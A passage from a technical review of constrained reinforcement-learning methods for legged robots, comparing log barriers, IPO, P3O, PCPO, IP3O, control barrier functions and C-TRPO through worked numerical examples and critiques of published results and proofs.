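A near-miss can still dominate a run's return if η is large compared with the reward per step. For example, a reward of 0.05 per step and a discount factor γ of 0.99 give a return of 5 over a long run. If η is 1 and the slack is usually 1, the barrier is usually zero. A single step with a slack of 0.001 then incurs a penalty of 6.9, which lowers the return from 5 to −1.9 if it comes at the start of the run.

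The value function, or critic, learns to predict returns by minimising its squared error. If one run in a hundred has such a near-miss, the best prediction for the starting state is 4.93. The returns of the 99 ordinary runs each differ from this by 0.07, and the return of the remaining run differs by 6.8, so that run accounts for 99 per cent of the squared error. A small batch usually contains no near-miss, and when one does appear, the prediction jumps. The critic then passes the jump back to earlier states. The actions that preceded the near-miss also get strongly negative advantages, even those that did not contribute to it.

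Values of η are also hard to compare between per-step and expected-cost barriers, because the per-step terms add up over the run. At γ = 0.99, a weight of 0.1 per step has the effect of a weight of 10 on the discounted return.

### A relaxed barrier in the reward of a 45-kilogram robot

A pure logarithm cannot be part of the reward of an untrained robot, which breaks limits constantly. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* uses a relaxed barrier from trajectory optimisation. With slack z, it is

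B(z) = log z, if z > δ,

B(z) = log δ − ½·[ ((z − 2δ)/δ)² − 1 ], if z ≤ δ.

The quadratic piece begins a distance δ inside the limit, where the two pieces agree in value, slope and curvature. The slope is 2/δ at the limit and (v + 2δ)/δ² at a violation of v. It keeps growing with the violation, unlike CSAC-LB's capped slope, but the penalties become very large.

Most constraints in the paper have a lower and an upper bound, and each bound adds 0.1·B to the reward at every step. The table gives some of the settings for walking on four legs.

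| Quantity | Permitted range | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Foot height relative to its target | above −0.08 m | 0.01 m |
| Height of the front of the body | 0.52 to 0.66 m | 0.04 m |
| Error in forward speed | −0.4 to 0.4 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Roll rate of the body | −0.3 to 0.3 rad/s | 0.3 rad/s |
| Joint speed | −8 to 8 rad/s | 2 rad/s |

The target for a swinging foot is 0.15 metres above the nearby terrain. A foot at that height is 0.08 metres inside its limit and contributes −0.25 to the reward at each time step. A foot that drags along flat ground is 0.07 metres beyond its limit and contributes −4.5, a penalty about eighteen times as large. The robot runs at 100 time steps per second, and its trot requires each foot to be up for about 21 of them per cycle, so one missed swing lowers the total reward by roughly 90.

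The roll-rate setting barely acts as a barrier. Because δ equals the distance from the centre of the range to either limit, any roll puts the robot on a quadratic piece of the penalty, and the penalty per step is only 0.08 higher at the limit than with no roll. The researchers chose a wide δ because a sharp penalty could hinder movement.

To handle the sharp penalties, they train one critic on the barrier reward and another on the standard reward, which covers velocity tracking and regularisation. They standardise each set of advantages to zero mean and unit standard deviation, then add the two with equal weight, so a burst of barrier penalties cannot outweigh the standard reward.

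A single extreme value can still weaken the rest of the barrier's feedback. If 99 barrier advantages are 1 or −1 and one is −100, standardising shrinks the 99 to about a tenth of their size. Standardising also makes the common weight of 0.1 irrelevant to the policy update, because doubling every barrier term also doubles the spread. Only the relative weights of the constraints and the values of δ affect the balance.

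Separate critics also address a problem like the one in the CSAC-LB experiments, where a robot learned to fall. A run ends early if any part other than a calf or foot touches something. If the barrier subtracts several points per step, ending the run avoids those losses, and in a combined return this could outweigh the penalty for ending early. The researchers put that penalty in the standard reward, where its size relative to the other standard terms does not depend on the barrier.

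They tried half and double the default δ in 2,000 simulated environments and saw no noticeable difference in velocity tracking. Halving δ nearly quadruples the penalty for a large violation, so the range is fairly wide. But velocity tracking measures task performance and is weak evidence of how well the robot kept to its limits. They add that a much smaller or larger δ can distort the motion, for example by making the robot lift its feet too high.

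On a treadmill, the robot, HOUND, galloped at 4.67 metres per second. Each foot stayed on the ground for 0.11 seconds, just inside the permitted range of 0.10 to 0.19 seconds. At 1.26 metres per second, the contact time was 0.40 seconds, with a permitted range of 0.29 to 0.43. The barrier evidently did not keep the contact time in the middle of its range when speed required otherwise, so this constraint shows little sign of conservatism.

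HOUND also climbed a 58-centimetre obstacle in all five attempts, and its successor, HOUND2, climbed a 67-centimetre obstacle in all five of its attempts. In simulation, a baseline without the barrier reward got worse at climbing during training and eventually stood still. The baseline also had no predefined gait, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the barrier's shape.

### Temporary limits for eleven constraints

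*CaT* (2024), which treats constraint violations as terminations, illustrates why a robot needs some tolerance early in training. In its simulated comparison, enforcing the constraints too strictly made learning fail completely. Another method, which ended a run whenever the robot violated a constraint, also failed, possibly because an untrained robot always violates some constraint and so never gets a useful signal.

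The IPO-based training in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* provides this tolerance by moving the limits. Six of its eleven constraints turn a per-step rule into an expected cost. The cost is 1 in a step where something undesirable happens and 0 otherwise, or a fraction of 1 for each joint or leg that breaks the rule. Most of these limits are 0.025, so the robot's body, for example, may touch the ground in up to 2.5 per cent of steps. The other five limit averages, such as the speed at which the feet slip.

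If the cost is 1 when a joint leaves its range and 0 otherwise, a joint just inside its range adds no cost, however often it gets there. The barrier keeps the joint away from the edge only because the policy's random actions would otherwise sometimes carry it across.

Before each update, the researchers replace a constraint's limit d with

max( d, C + ρ·d ),

where C is the current policy's cost and ρ, which the paper calls α, is normally 0.02. If the robot's body touches the ground in 40 per cent of steps, the temporary limit is 40.05 per cent. The slack is then only 0.05 percentage points, so the barrier pushes strongly towards fewer contacts. If the next policy has contacts in 35 per cent of steps, the limit drops to 35.05 per cent, and so on until the original limit takes over.

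At the start of an update, the slack is the larger of d − C and ρ·d, so the effective multiplier is at most η/(ρ·d). Like the cap in OmniSafe's IPO, this bound fails if the task requires a larger multiplier. The temporary limit rises and falls with the cost, so the rule does not prevent the cost from gradually drifting past the real limit.

An experiment that varied t (that is, 1/η) and ρ on the Raibo robot fits this analysis. The researchers do not report the ratio η/ρ, which determines the cap for any given limit.

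| t | ρ | η/ρ | Unwanted body motion (limit 0.35) | Gait mismatch (limit 0.25) | Foot slip (limit 0.2 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The two settings with the lowest cap both exceeded the limit on unwanted body motion by almost the same amount, although one had a large ρ and the other a small η. Well inside the limits, only η matters, so reducing ρ from 0.02 to 0.002 hardly changed the final costs. Setting t = 10 lowered all the costs but also made the robot follow speed commands less well, which is conservatism caused by a heavy barrier.

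If a run ends outside a limit, lowering ρ may therefore be better than raising η. A lower ρ does not reduce reward once the policy is well inside the limit, but it slows early training. The line search rejects any step that would raise a cost by more than ρ·d, and the researchers saw smaller policy updates with a small ρ, especially at the start of training.

The formula fails as printed for the constraint on foot clearance. The cost is the negative of the foot's height, and its limit is −0.07 metres. If the robot lifts its feet only 0.05 metres, the temporary limit is −0.05 − 0.0014 metres, which is below the current cost, so the slack is negative and the logarithm is undefined. The code presumably uses the absolute value of the limit or shifts the cost.

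Simulated versions of all seven robots, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms, met every limit with t = 100 and ρ = 0.02. The researchers also recorded the real Raibo walking outdoors for about 25 minutes. Its average costs for exceeding its joint-angle, joint-speed and torque ranges were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, well below 0.025. These were the only constraints its sensors could check directly.

The researchers also trained Raibo with P3O, a version of PPO with an exact penalty. P3O's policy ended at or close to several limits. IPO's policy kept a margin and still earned a higher reward (−0.242 versus −0.271), so the margin was not a sign of conservatism. The researchers explain that the barrier continues to guide the policy after the policy has met a limit, for example by reducing foot slip further.

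Eleven constraints added little to IPO's computing time, whereas the time for CPO's policy update grew in proportion to the number of constraints. Using one network with a separate output for each cost also saved time. With ten constraints, computing the cost predictions and cost advantages took 0.23 seconds per iteration with this network, compared with 0.56 seconds with ten separate networks of the same size.

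### Normalised costs and a limit that IPO cannot set to zero

Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, compared five kinds of algorithm on ANYmal C, a simulated four-legged robot, with a joint-speed limit of 6 radians per second. Their version of IPO normalises both advantages. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost advantages in a batch, they rewrite the constraint as

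( (1 − γ)·(C − d) + μ )/σ + average normalised cost advantage ≤ 0,

where the average is over the new policy's actions. The slack is minus the left-hand side, and is now in units of σ.

Normalisation changes the weight of the cost in a linear penalty such as P3O's. Without it, P3O needed five rounds of tuning, which raised the penalty weight from 1 to 120 and reduced violations from 62 to about 1 per episode. With normalisation, a weight of 1 gave 0.49 violations per episode at the first attempt.

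For IPO, dividing the slack s by σ makes almost no difference. Since log(s/σ) = log s − log σ and σ is constant during an update, the gradient stays the same apart from the effect of clipping. Normalising the reward advantage does matter, because it makes the effect of η independent of the reward scale.

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* describes a different arrangement, which standardises the cost advantages but leaves the slack in its original units. σ therefore does not cancel, and the effective multiplier becomes η/(σ·s). If an event with a cost of 1 happens once in 1,000 steps, σ is roughly 0.03, so standardising raises the event's weight about thirtyfold. That increase is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that constraints already satisfied have almost no effect.

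Lee and colleagues wanted no violations, so they set the limit to zero for most of the algorithms. IPO cannot use a limit of zero, because the cost is never negative and no policy would have positive slack, so they tuned its limit instead.

| Limit d | η | η/d | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 24.97 | 2.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 24.64 | 2.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 24.67 | 1.33 |
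| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 22.19 | 1.69 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 | 22.52 | 1.24 |

They selected the setting with d = 0.1. It had the highest reward among the constrained algorithms in their final comparison, close to the 24.96 of unconstrained PPO, which had 533 violations per episode. For their robot experiments, however, they chose normalised P3O, which had a reward of 24.13, because IPO was sensitive to its limit.

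The ratio η/d, which is the minimum value of the effective multiplier, may explain this sensitivity. Tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles that minimum and makes the barrier heavier, even if η stays the same. In both settings with a ratio of 1, reward fell by about a tenth while violations hardly changed. The rewards had standard deviations of around 2 in those settings, so the pattern is only suggestive, but anyone who tightens a limit should probably lower η in proportion. The last setting did not quite test this, because it halved both η and the limit and so kept the ratio at 1.

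A 2024 conference version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, covers three robot models. More recent work applies constrained training to humanoids. *ECO* (2026) constrains the energy a humanoid uses to walk, and *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* constrains the smoothness of its motion.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function also acts on each state, but it limits how fast the state may approach the edge of a safe set instead of adding a penalty to the reward. Let h be positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. (Kushwaha and Biron use the opposite sign.) In discrete time, the condition is

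h(next state) ≥ (1 − c)·h(current state),

with c between 0 and 1. The system may use up at most a fraction c of its remaining room in one step. LB-SGD applies a similar rule to the policy's parameters when it keeps at least half of the slack.

With c = 0.1, a joint 0.5 radians from its limit may move at most 0.05 radians closer in the next step, and a joint 0.05 radians away may move at most 0.005 radians closer. Getting from 0.5 to 0.05 radians away takes at least 22 steps. With c = 0.5 it takes at least four, and with c = 1 the joint may reach its limit in one step.

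Most of the algorithms that Kushwaha and Biron cover enforce the condition with a filter. The policy proposes an action, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest action that satisfies the condition. This can prevent violations even during training, provided that the model of the system is accurate and a suitable action exists. Near the edge of the safe set there may be no such action, so some methods permit a violation and add a penalty for it, whose weight must also be chosen.

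Filtering restricts exploration because the agent never observes the results of the actions the filter replaces. The restriction is most severe when the safe set is small or when uncertainty about the model requires a wide margin. The filter can also bias learning if the algorithm credits the proposed action with the outcome of the action the robot took. However, Kushwaha and Biron cite reductions of 30 to 60 per cent in the samples needed to reach a safety threshold on pendulum and car-following tasks, because the agent wastes no runs on unsafe actions.

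Model error shrinks the usable part of the safe set. Suppose the model predicts a joint angle with a standard error of 0.001 radians per step, and the filter allows for β times that error. The joint can hold its position only if c·h ≥ 0.001·β. With c = 0.1 and β = 3, it cannot hold a position within 0.03 radians of the limit, and the agent learns little about that strip.

One remedy is to enlarge the certified set as data accumulate, an approach Kushwaha and Biron regard as underdeveloped for barrier functions. It requires a rule for how much evidence justifies a larger set. In the example, lowering β from 3 to 2 immediately narrows the strip to 0.02 radians, but makes it more likely that an error carries the joint past the limit. Keeping β at 3 and waiting for the standard error to fall is safer but slower. The designer therefore has to tune β as well as c. One algorithm in the review adjusts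 its barrier whenever a measure of constraint violation passes a preset threshold, which also needs tuning.

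## Penalties that start before the limit is reached: PCPO and IP3O

Control barrier functions restrict individual states. Two algorithms from 2025, PCPO and IP3O, go back to limiting a policy's expected cost, and both start penalizing the policy before the cost reaches the limit. Both address the complaint that the multiplier in Lagrangian methods grows only after a violation, so the cost overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it.

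### How a multiplier falls behind

The one-parameter example shows the lag if the limit is 250 and the step size is 20. The correct multiplier is 1, and each batch changes the cost by 20·(1 − λ), where λ is the current multiplier. Suppose λ starts at 0, cannot exceed 2, and changes after each batch by 0.01 times the excess cost, as in the PCPO preprint's Lagrangian baselines.

| Batch | Cost | Multiplier after the batch |
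|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0 |
| 2 | 270 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 286 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 295 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 286 | 1.81 |
| 8 | 249 | 1.99 |
| 11 | 205 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 231 | 0 |

The multiplier reaches its correct value in batch 4, but by then the cost is 45 above the limit, and this excess keeps raising the multiplier. When the cost gets back to the limit in batch 8, the multiplier is still almost 2, so the cost keeps falling, to 205. By batch 15 the cost is 251, the multiplier is near zero, and the cycle starts again.

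A log barrier with η = 20 avoids the cycle because its multiplier depends only on the current slack. The cost rises from 200 to 212, 221, 227 and 230 over the next four batches, then stays at 230. This leaves 20 units of the budget unused, each of which would have added one unit of reward. An η below 10 would reduce this loss, but the step size would then be too large for the barrier's curvature.

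Adding 0.05 times the current excess to the Lagrangian method's stored multiplier also removes the swings, without moving the optimum. This is the proportional part of a PID controller, a standard feedback rule. The cost still exceeds the limit for a while, peaking at 270, but each later batch removes a fifth of the remaining excess. Lag is therefore a good reason to avoid a plain Lagrangian method, but a weaker reason to start the penalty early.

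### PCPO's barrier and exploration bonus

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a barrier with a bonus for exploring near the limit. The barrier is the log-barrier extension of Kervadec and colleagues, applied to the policy's expected cost. The preprint uses τ for 1/η, with a default of 20, so η is 0.05 and the barrier becomes a straight line with a slope of 20 once the slack falls to 0.0025.

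The barrier has no activation threshold. Its slope, which moves the policy, is η/s at any slack s above η², so the barrier only gets weaker far from the limit. Yang and colleagues describe it as switching on automatically near the limit, and their illustration shows a positive penalty once the slack is below 1, but that is only where the logarithm changes sign.

Their picture of the Lagrangian method is also misleading because it shows a penalty of zero whenever the constraint holds. That is true of an exact penalty, but a Lagrangian multiplier that has grown after earlier violations still penalizes cost inside the limit, as in batches 9 to 13 of the example.

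The bonus, which the preprint calls a constraint-aware intrinsic reward, does have a threshold. For each sampled action it is

gate · softmax( β·|A_C| / ((1 − γ)·s) ),

where A_C is the action's cost advantage and β is 1 by default. The softmax converts the scores into positive weights. The gate rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the slack shrinks past a chosen margin, and in the preprint it stays open after a violation. The conference version, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), opens the gate within a band on both sides of the limit, with a width proportional to the limit, so a large violation closes it again.

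Because the formula uses the absolute value of A_C, an action that raises the cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount. The preprint says that the bonus is active only when the policy is moving towards lower cost, but the formula does not enforce this. The bonus encourages the agent to try actions with a strong effect on cost, which may improve its cost estimates but may also lead it to exceed the limit.

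PCPO updates the policy with a trust-region step of nearly fixed size, measured by how much the action probabilities change. A steep barrier can therefore change the step's direction but not lengthen it, which protects the policy from the huge updates that IPO permits. However, the steps also don't shrink as the policy approaches the optimum, so gradient noise can keep the policy moving.

### What the theorems on PCPO assume

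Yang and colleagues bound the gap between the barrier problem and the constrained problem by mη for m constraints, plus the largest possible contribution of the bonus. Lowering η shrinks only the mη term. The proof assumes that the constrained optimum nearly satisfies the barrier problem's optimality conditions, and it has the same weakness as IPO's proof for policies that are not concave in their parameters.

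Another theorem gives a lower bound on the change in the objective at each update. Every term in that bound is negative, so it restricts how far the objective can fall but does not guarantee improvement. The final formula also omits a factor of τ that appears in the derivation. With one constraint, a limit of 250 and τ = 20, the term for the limit should be −5,000 instead of −250.

The strongest claim is that PCPO's cumulative violations are lower than those of Lagrangian methods by a gap that grows without bound. The proposition states this for every problem and starting policy, but it can't hold when the limit is so loose that a Lagrangian run never violates it. PCPO would then need a negative total violation, which the definition rules out. The proof infers that PCPO's actual costs are lower because its lower bound on improvement is better. A better worst-case bound does not imply this,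 and restoring the missing τ removes most of the difference between the bounds.

Yang and colleagues claim that the bonus improves each update, assuming that it moves the policy away from the limit and leaves the reward term roughly unchanged. The first assumption is doubtful because of the absolute value in the formula.

### PCPO on six tasks

Yang and colleagues trained four simulated robots to run under a speed limit, with a cost of 1 for every step above it. They set each cost limit to half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent. Training used 10 million samples for Hopper and Walker and 30 million for Ant and HalfCheetah, with six seeds. The conference version adds IPO and APPO to the preprint's four baselines. APPO is a Lagrangian method with an extra term to damp oscillation. The table gives average return, with cost in brackets.

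| Task and cost limit | IPO | APPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,096 (247) | 1,150 (249) | 1,307 (259) | 1,342 (239) |
| Walker, 333 | 3,138 (344) | 2,798 (336) | 2,785 (295) | 3,572 (313) |
| Ant, 465 | 3,966 (505) | 3,469 (460) | 3,444 (467) | 3,752 (449) |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,835 (476) | 3,373 (449) | 3,303 (515) | 3,747 (432) |

On all four tasks, PCPO had the highest return of any method whose average cost met the limit. It used between 94 and 97 per cent of its budget. Its results also varied much less than TRPO-Lagrangian's. On HalfCheetah, the 95 per cent interval for cost was ±16 for PCPO and ±294 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

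In the preprint's two circle tasks, where a robot must move in a circle without crossing a boundary, PCPO left about 11 per cent of its budget unused and still had the highest return of the five methods. On PointCircle, its return was 49.5 at a cost of 89, compared with 48.3 at a cost of 102 for TRPO-Lagrangian. The unused budget is therefore not evidence of conservatism relative to these baselines, although a better-trained policy closer to the limit might achieve a higher return.

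PCPO's safety margin was thin. When Yang and colleagues tested the trained agents on ten new random seeds, its average cost slightly exceeded the limits on both Hopper (252.5) and Ant (465.9).

The results are hard to attribute to the early penalty. IPO also penalises early, yet it broke the limit on three of the four running tasks. It uses a different optimiser from PCPO and lacks the bonus and the straight-line extension. Yang and colleagues treat TRPO-Lagrangian as PCPO without the early penalty, but it also lacks the bonus. Its multiplier cannot exceed 2, whereas PCPO's can reach 20, so the comparison would favour PCPO in a task that needs a multiplier above 2.

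A separate ablation removes only the bonus, and another replaces the barrier with a quadratic or an exponential function. The preprint presents both as learning curves without final numbers, and reports that the log-barrier extension was the most stable. The quadratic is a weak baseline because it is the squared distance from the limit, so it also penalises a policy for keeping its cost below the limit and pushes that cost up.

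Yang and colleagues also tested four values of τ and found that reward and cost both rose with τ, the same trade-off as in IPO. They describe PCPO as robust to τ because even the smallest value gave an acceptable reward.

The pseudocode as printed would not enforce these limits. It computes the discounted cost, which cannot exceed 100 when the cost per step is at most 1 and γ is 0.99, so a limit of 250 could never be reached. The experiments presumably used the undiscounted cost.

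### P3O, a penalty that starts at the limit

IP3O modifies an algorithm called P3O, which Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built by adding an exact penalty to PPO. For each constraint, P3O predicts the new policy's excess cost as

x = average clipped cost advantage + (1 − γ)·(C − d),

where C is the current policy's cost. It then maximises PPO's clipped reward objective minus w·max(0, x) for every constraint. The penalty weight w is κ in the paper. Unlike IPO, P3O clips the cost term too, and it can start from an unsafe policy.

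Zhang and colleagues prove that P3O's objective and the constrained problem have the same solutions if w is at least as large as the largest correct multiplier, a condition that *CSPO* repeats. In fact, w must be strictly larger than that multiplier. In the one-parameter example with w = λ = 1, the penalty beyond the limit exactly cancels the extra reward, so every unsafe θ is as good as the best safe one. The proof also assumes that the constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian, which is the same weak step as in IPO's proof.

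A very large w causes a different problem. P3O estimates a new policy's costs from states the old policy visited, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from this grows in proportion to w. They suggest either raising w gradually up to a maximum or normalising the advantages and keeping w fixed.

They compared P3O with three other algorithms on two tasks, with five seeds each. The table again gives return, with cost in brackets.

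| Task and cost limit | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle, 50 | 253.9 (46.2) | 214.5 (57.7) | 189.8 (27.7) | 232.1 (34.5) |
| PointGather, 0.5 | 4.57 (0.51) | 3.11 (0.73) | 3.49 (0.48) | 3.14 (0.51) |

PPO-Lagrangian left almost half of its cost budget unused on AntCircle and earned a quarter less reward than P3O, so a reactive multiplier can also be conservative. P3O's cost stayed close to the limit on both tasks, and its average slightly exceeded the limit on PointGather. Zhang and colleagues regard convergence to the limit as a strength because it leaves the policy more room to earn reward, but it also allows an ordinary estimation error to hide a violation.

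### IP3O's incentive for staying inside

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace P3O's hinge, max(0, x), with a curve called CELU:

CELU(x) = x, if x ≥ 0,

CELU(x) = α·(exp(x/α) − 1), if x < 0.

Above the limit, the penalty is the same straight line as in P3O. Below the limit, CELU is negative, so the agent receives an incentive for keeping its cost down. At a slack of s, the slope is w·exp(−s/α), which equals w at the limit and decays exponentially as the slack grows. The incentive never exceeds w·α. Hazra and colleagues rejected Leaky ReLU because its slope below the limit is constant, so it would keep rewarding caution however safe the policy already was.

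P3O imposes a penalty only after a violation, but IPO's log barrier has a slope everywhere inside the limit. The IP3O paper is therefore wrong to say that both methods penalize only after a violation. IP3O differs from IPO in that its incentive fades exponentially with the slack s, while the slope of a log barrier fades only as 1/s. IP3O's slope is also capped at w.

IP3O's optimum lies where the slope of the incentive equals the correct multiplier λ, which leaves a slack of α·log(w/λ). With α = 0.5 and w = 20λ, the slack is 1.5, or 6 per cent of Hazra and colleagues' limit of 25. Doubling w adds only 0.35 to the slack, whereas doubling η in a log barrier doubles it.

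The slack may be larger in their experiments, where w (their η) is 20. Their formula for x omits P3O's factor of 1 − γ, so a unit of cost counts in full while a unit of discounted return counts as 0.01. If the advantages are not normalised, a task in which a unit of cost is worth a unit of return has w/λ = 2,000 and a slack of 3.8.

This inward shift contradicts their theorem that IP3O has the same solutions as the constrained problem whenever w ≥ λ. The proof requires w·CELU(x) ≥ λ·x when the constraint holds, on the grounds that CELU is never below −α. But the inequality fails for w = 20, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and x = −0.1, where the left side is −1.8 and the right side is −0.1. According to the paper's own supplement, the function limits the optimal reward because the policy keeps reducing cost after meeting the limit.

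The supplement proposes cutting off the incentive once it has nearly reached its maximum. With a cut-off at 90 per cent, the policy in the example would settle at a slack of 1.15 instead of 1.5, which is still inside the limit. Hazra and colleagues did not need the cut-off in practice.

### IP3O on three benchmarks

Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with eight constrained algorithms, including IPO, P3O and a Lagrangian method with a PID controller. They used a different α for each benchmark. One of the eight algorithms, Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization, is also abbreviated PCPO but is unrelated to the PCPO in this section.

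| Benchmark | α | Reported result for IP3O |
|---|---|---|
| Running under a speed limit | 0.5 | Met the limit, with better returns than other methods that did |
| Safety Gymnasium navigation | 0.1 | Frequent violations, but much better rewards |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 1.0 | Best compliance, with slightly lower reward |

The IP3O paper attributes the lower returns of IPO and P3O on the running tasks to a sharp change in gradient near the limit. On the navigation tasks, however, IPO had higher returns than IP3O but exceeded the limit. The shape of the penalty alone does not obviously explain both results.

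On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, α = 0.1 gave higher reward than α = 0.5 but led to frequent violations, and raising α above 0.5 improved safety little further. IP3O also learned policies that met several cost limits on two navigation tasks. The paper does not vary w, gives its results as plots without a table of returns and costs, and does not state the number of seeds.

Hazra and colleagues also trained groups of ten simulated cars to share an intersection and a parking lot. IP3O's collective reward was comparable to that of the multi-agent versions of PPO and P3O. The experiment focused on reward, so it adds little evidence about constraint violations.

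### Early and late penalties when the cost is noisy

As α approaches zero, IP3O turns into P3O, so the test of α comes closer than any other in the two papers to isolating the effect of starting the penalty early. Its result fits the formula for the slack. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the inward shift five times as large, which lowers reward and leaves more room for errors in the measured cost. Lowering P3O's limit by the same amount would also leave more room, but neither paper includes that control. The gain in safety may therefore come entirely from the extra margin, rather than from starting the penalty early.

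A smoother penalty should also make the gradient less noisy. P3O multiplies the cost gradient by w when the measured cost exceeds the limit and by 0 otherwise. If w is twenty times λ, the multiplier averages λ, the correct value, when one batch in twenty shows a violation. Under a normal approximation, this happens when the expected cost is 1.6 standard errors below the limit. Noise therefore moves the optimum of a late penalty inward as well, and P3O's guarantee of an unchanged optimum holds only for exact costs.

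The table compares the two penalties for w = 20λ and α = 0.5, assuming normally distributed errors in the measured cost. The multiplier's typical error is in multiples of λ.

| Standard error of the cost | P3O: slack | P3O: error in multiplier | IP3O: slack | IP3O: error in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 6.7 | 11 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 4.2 |

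When the standard error is well below α, the early start makes the multiplier about twenty times less noisy but adds 1.3 units of slack. When the standard error is well above α, almost every measured cost falls on the flat or the straight part of the curve, and IP3O behaves like P3O. The last two rows correspond to 500 and 20 episodes in the illustrative task from the LB-SGD discussion.

Hazra and colleagues collected 5,000 steps per round of training, or only five episodes in the navigation tasks. With α = 0.1, those episodes would need to have very similar costs for the smooth part of the curve to matter. A larger α would make the smooth part matter more but also increase the slack.

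PCPO's barrier has a wider transition. The relative error in its multiplier is roughly the standard error of the cost divided by the slack. On the running tasks, where the final slack is 10 to 20, a standard error of 3 would change the multiplier by 15 to 30 per cent.

Neither paper measures gradient variance. Yang and colleagues report confidence intervals for reward and cost, which reflect differences between seeds, and Hazra and colleagues rely on learning curves. A narrow interval can result from a less noisy gradient, but also from smaller steps or an optimum further inside the limit. To separate these causes, one could freeze a policy near the limit, compute the gradient from many independent batches, and compare its spread under a penalty that starts early and one that starts late, both with the same final slack.

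## Barriers in the trust region and along the central path: C-TRPO and C3PO

PCPO and IP3O penalise cost inside the limit, so even perfect training leaves some slack. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf's *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) leaves the reward objective unchanged and puts the barrier into the rule that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Their algorithm, Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), takes smaller steps towards the limit as the slack shrinks, but its objective does not push the policy away from the limit. Their later algorithm, Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization (C3PO), turns the same idea into a penalty for PPO.

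### A distance that depends on the slack

TRPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward within a distance δ of the current policy. It measures distance by the KL divergence, D_KL, which grows as the action probabilities of the two policies move apart. C-TRPO adds a barrier divergence, D_B, so its update is to

maximise the average reward advantage subject to D_KL + β·D_B ≤ δ,

where β sets the weight of the barrier. D_B comes from a convex function φ that becomes infinitely steep as the slack goes to zero. If s is the current slack and x is the rise in cost that the cost advantages predict for the new policy, then

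D_B = φ(s − x) − φ(s) + φ′(s)·x.

This is the height of φ at the new slack above its tangent at the current slack. For a log barrier, φ(s) = −log s, and the expression simplifies to

D_B = −log(1 − u) − u, with u = x/s.

Here u is the fraction of the slack that the update would use. D_B is 0.19 if the update uses half of the slack, 1.4 if it uses nine tenths, and infinite if it uses all of it.

In practice, C-TRPO replaces the distance with a quadratic approximation whose curvature is

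H = F + β·φ″(s)·∇C·∇Cᵀ,

where F is the curvature of D_KL. It moves in the direction H⁻¹·∇R as far as δ allows, and a line search then shortens the step if the actual distance is too large. In the one-parameter example with F = 1, the longest step is √(2δ/(1 + β·φ″(s))). The table gives its length for δ = 0.01 and β = 1. The last column is for φ(s) = s·log s, the version that Milosevic and colleagues used in their experiments because it performed better.

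| Slack | TRPO | C-TRPO with −log s | C-TRPO with s·log s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.0014 | 0.014 |

With the log barrier, an update close to the limit uses about 14 per cent of the remaining slack s. With s·log s, the curvature grows only as 1/s, and at a slack of 0.01 the proposed step is longer than the slack, so the line search has to shorten it. The divergence is also finite for an update that reaches the limit, where it equals s. Once s is below δ/β, the barrier term alone cannot stop an update from using all the slack, and C-TRPO relies on a hard cut-off at the predicted limit, as CPO does. The proof that C-TRPO becomes CPO as β goes to zero assumes that the divergence is infinite at the limit, which is true for the log barrier but not for the version used in the experiments.

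The s·log s version also depends on the units of cost. Its divergence is s times a function of u, so measuring the same cost in units a hundred times smaller makes the barrier a hundred times stronger. The log version's divergence depends only on u, so changing the units doesn't affect it.

### Small steps in one direction only

The extra curvature acts only along the cost gradient, so C-TRPO does not have to shorten steps that run along the limit. Suppose a policy has two parameters, one that raises the cost and one that leaves it unchanged, and the reward rises equally fast with both. At a slack of 0.1, TRPO would change each parameter by 0.1. C-TRPO with the log barrier changes the first by 0.0014 and the second by 0.14, because damping the first leaves more of the permitted distance for the second. LB-SGD shortens the whole step, including the part that leaves the cost unchanged.

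Progress towards the limit is still slow. In the one-parameter example, reducing the slack from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 15 updates with the log barrier, and the policy earns less reward than it could until then. If there is also reward to gain along the limit, as in the two-parameter example, an update uses only 1.4 per cent of the slack. A run that ends early can therefore look conservative, even though the algorithm does not shift the optimum.

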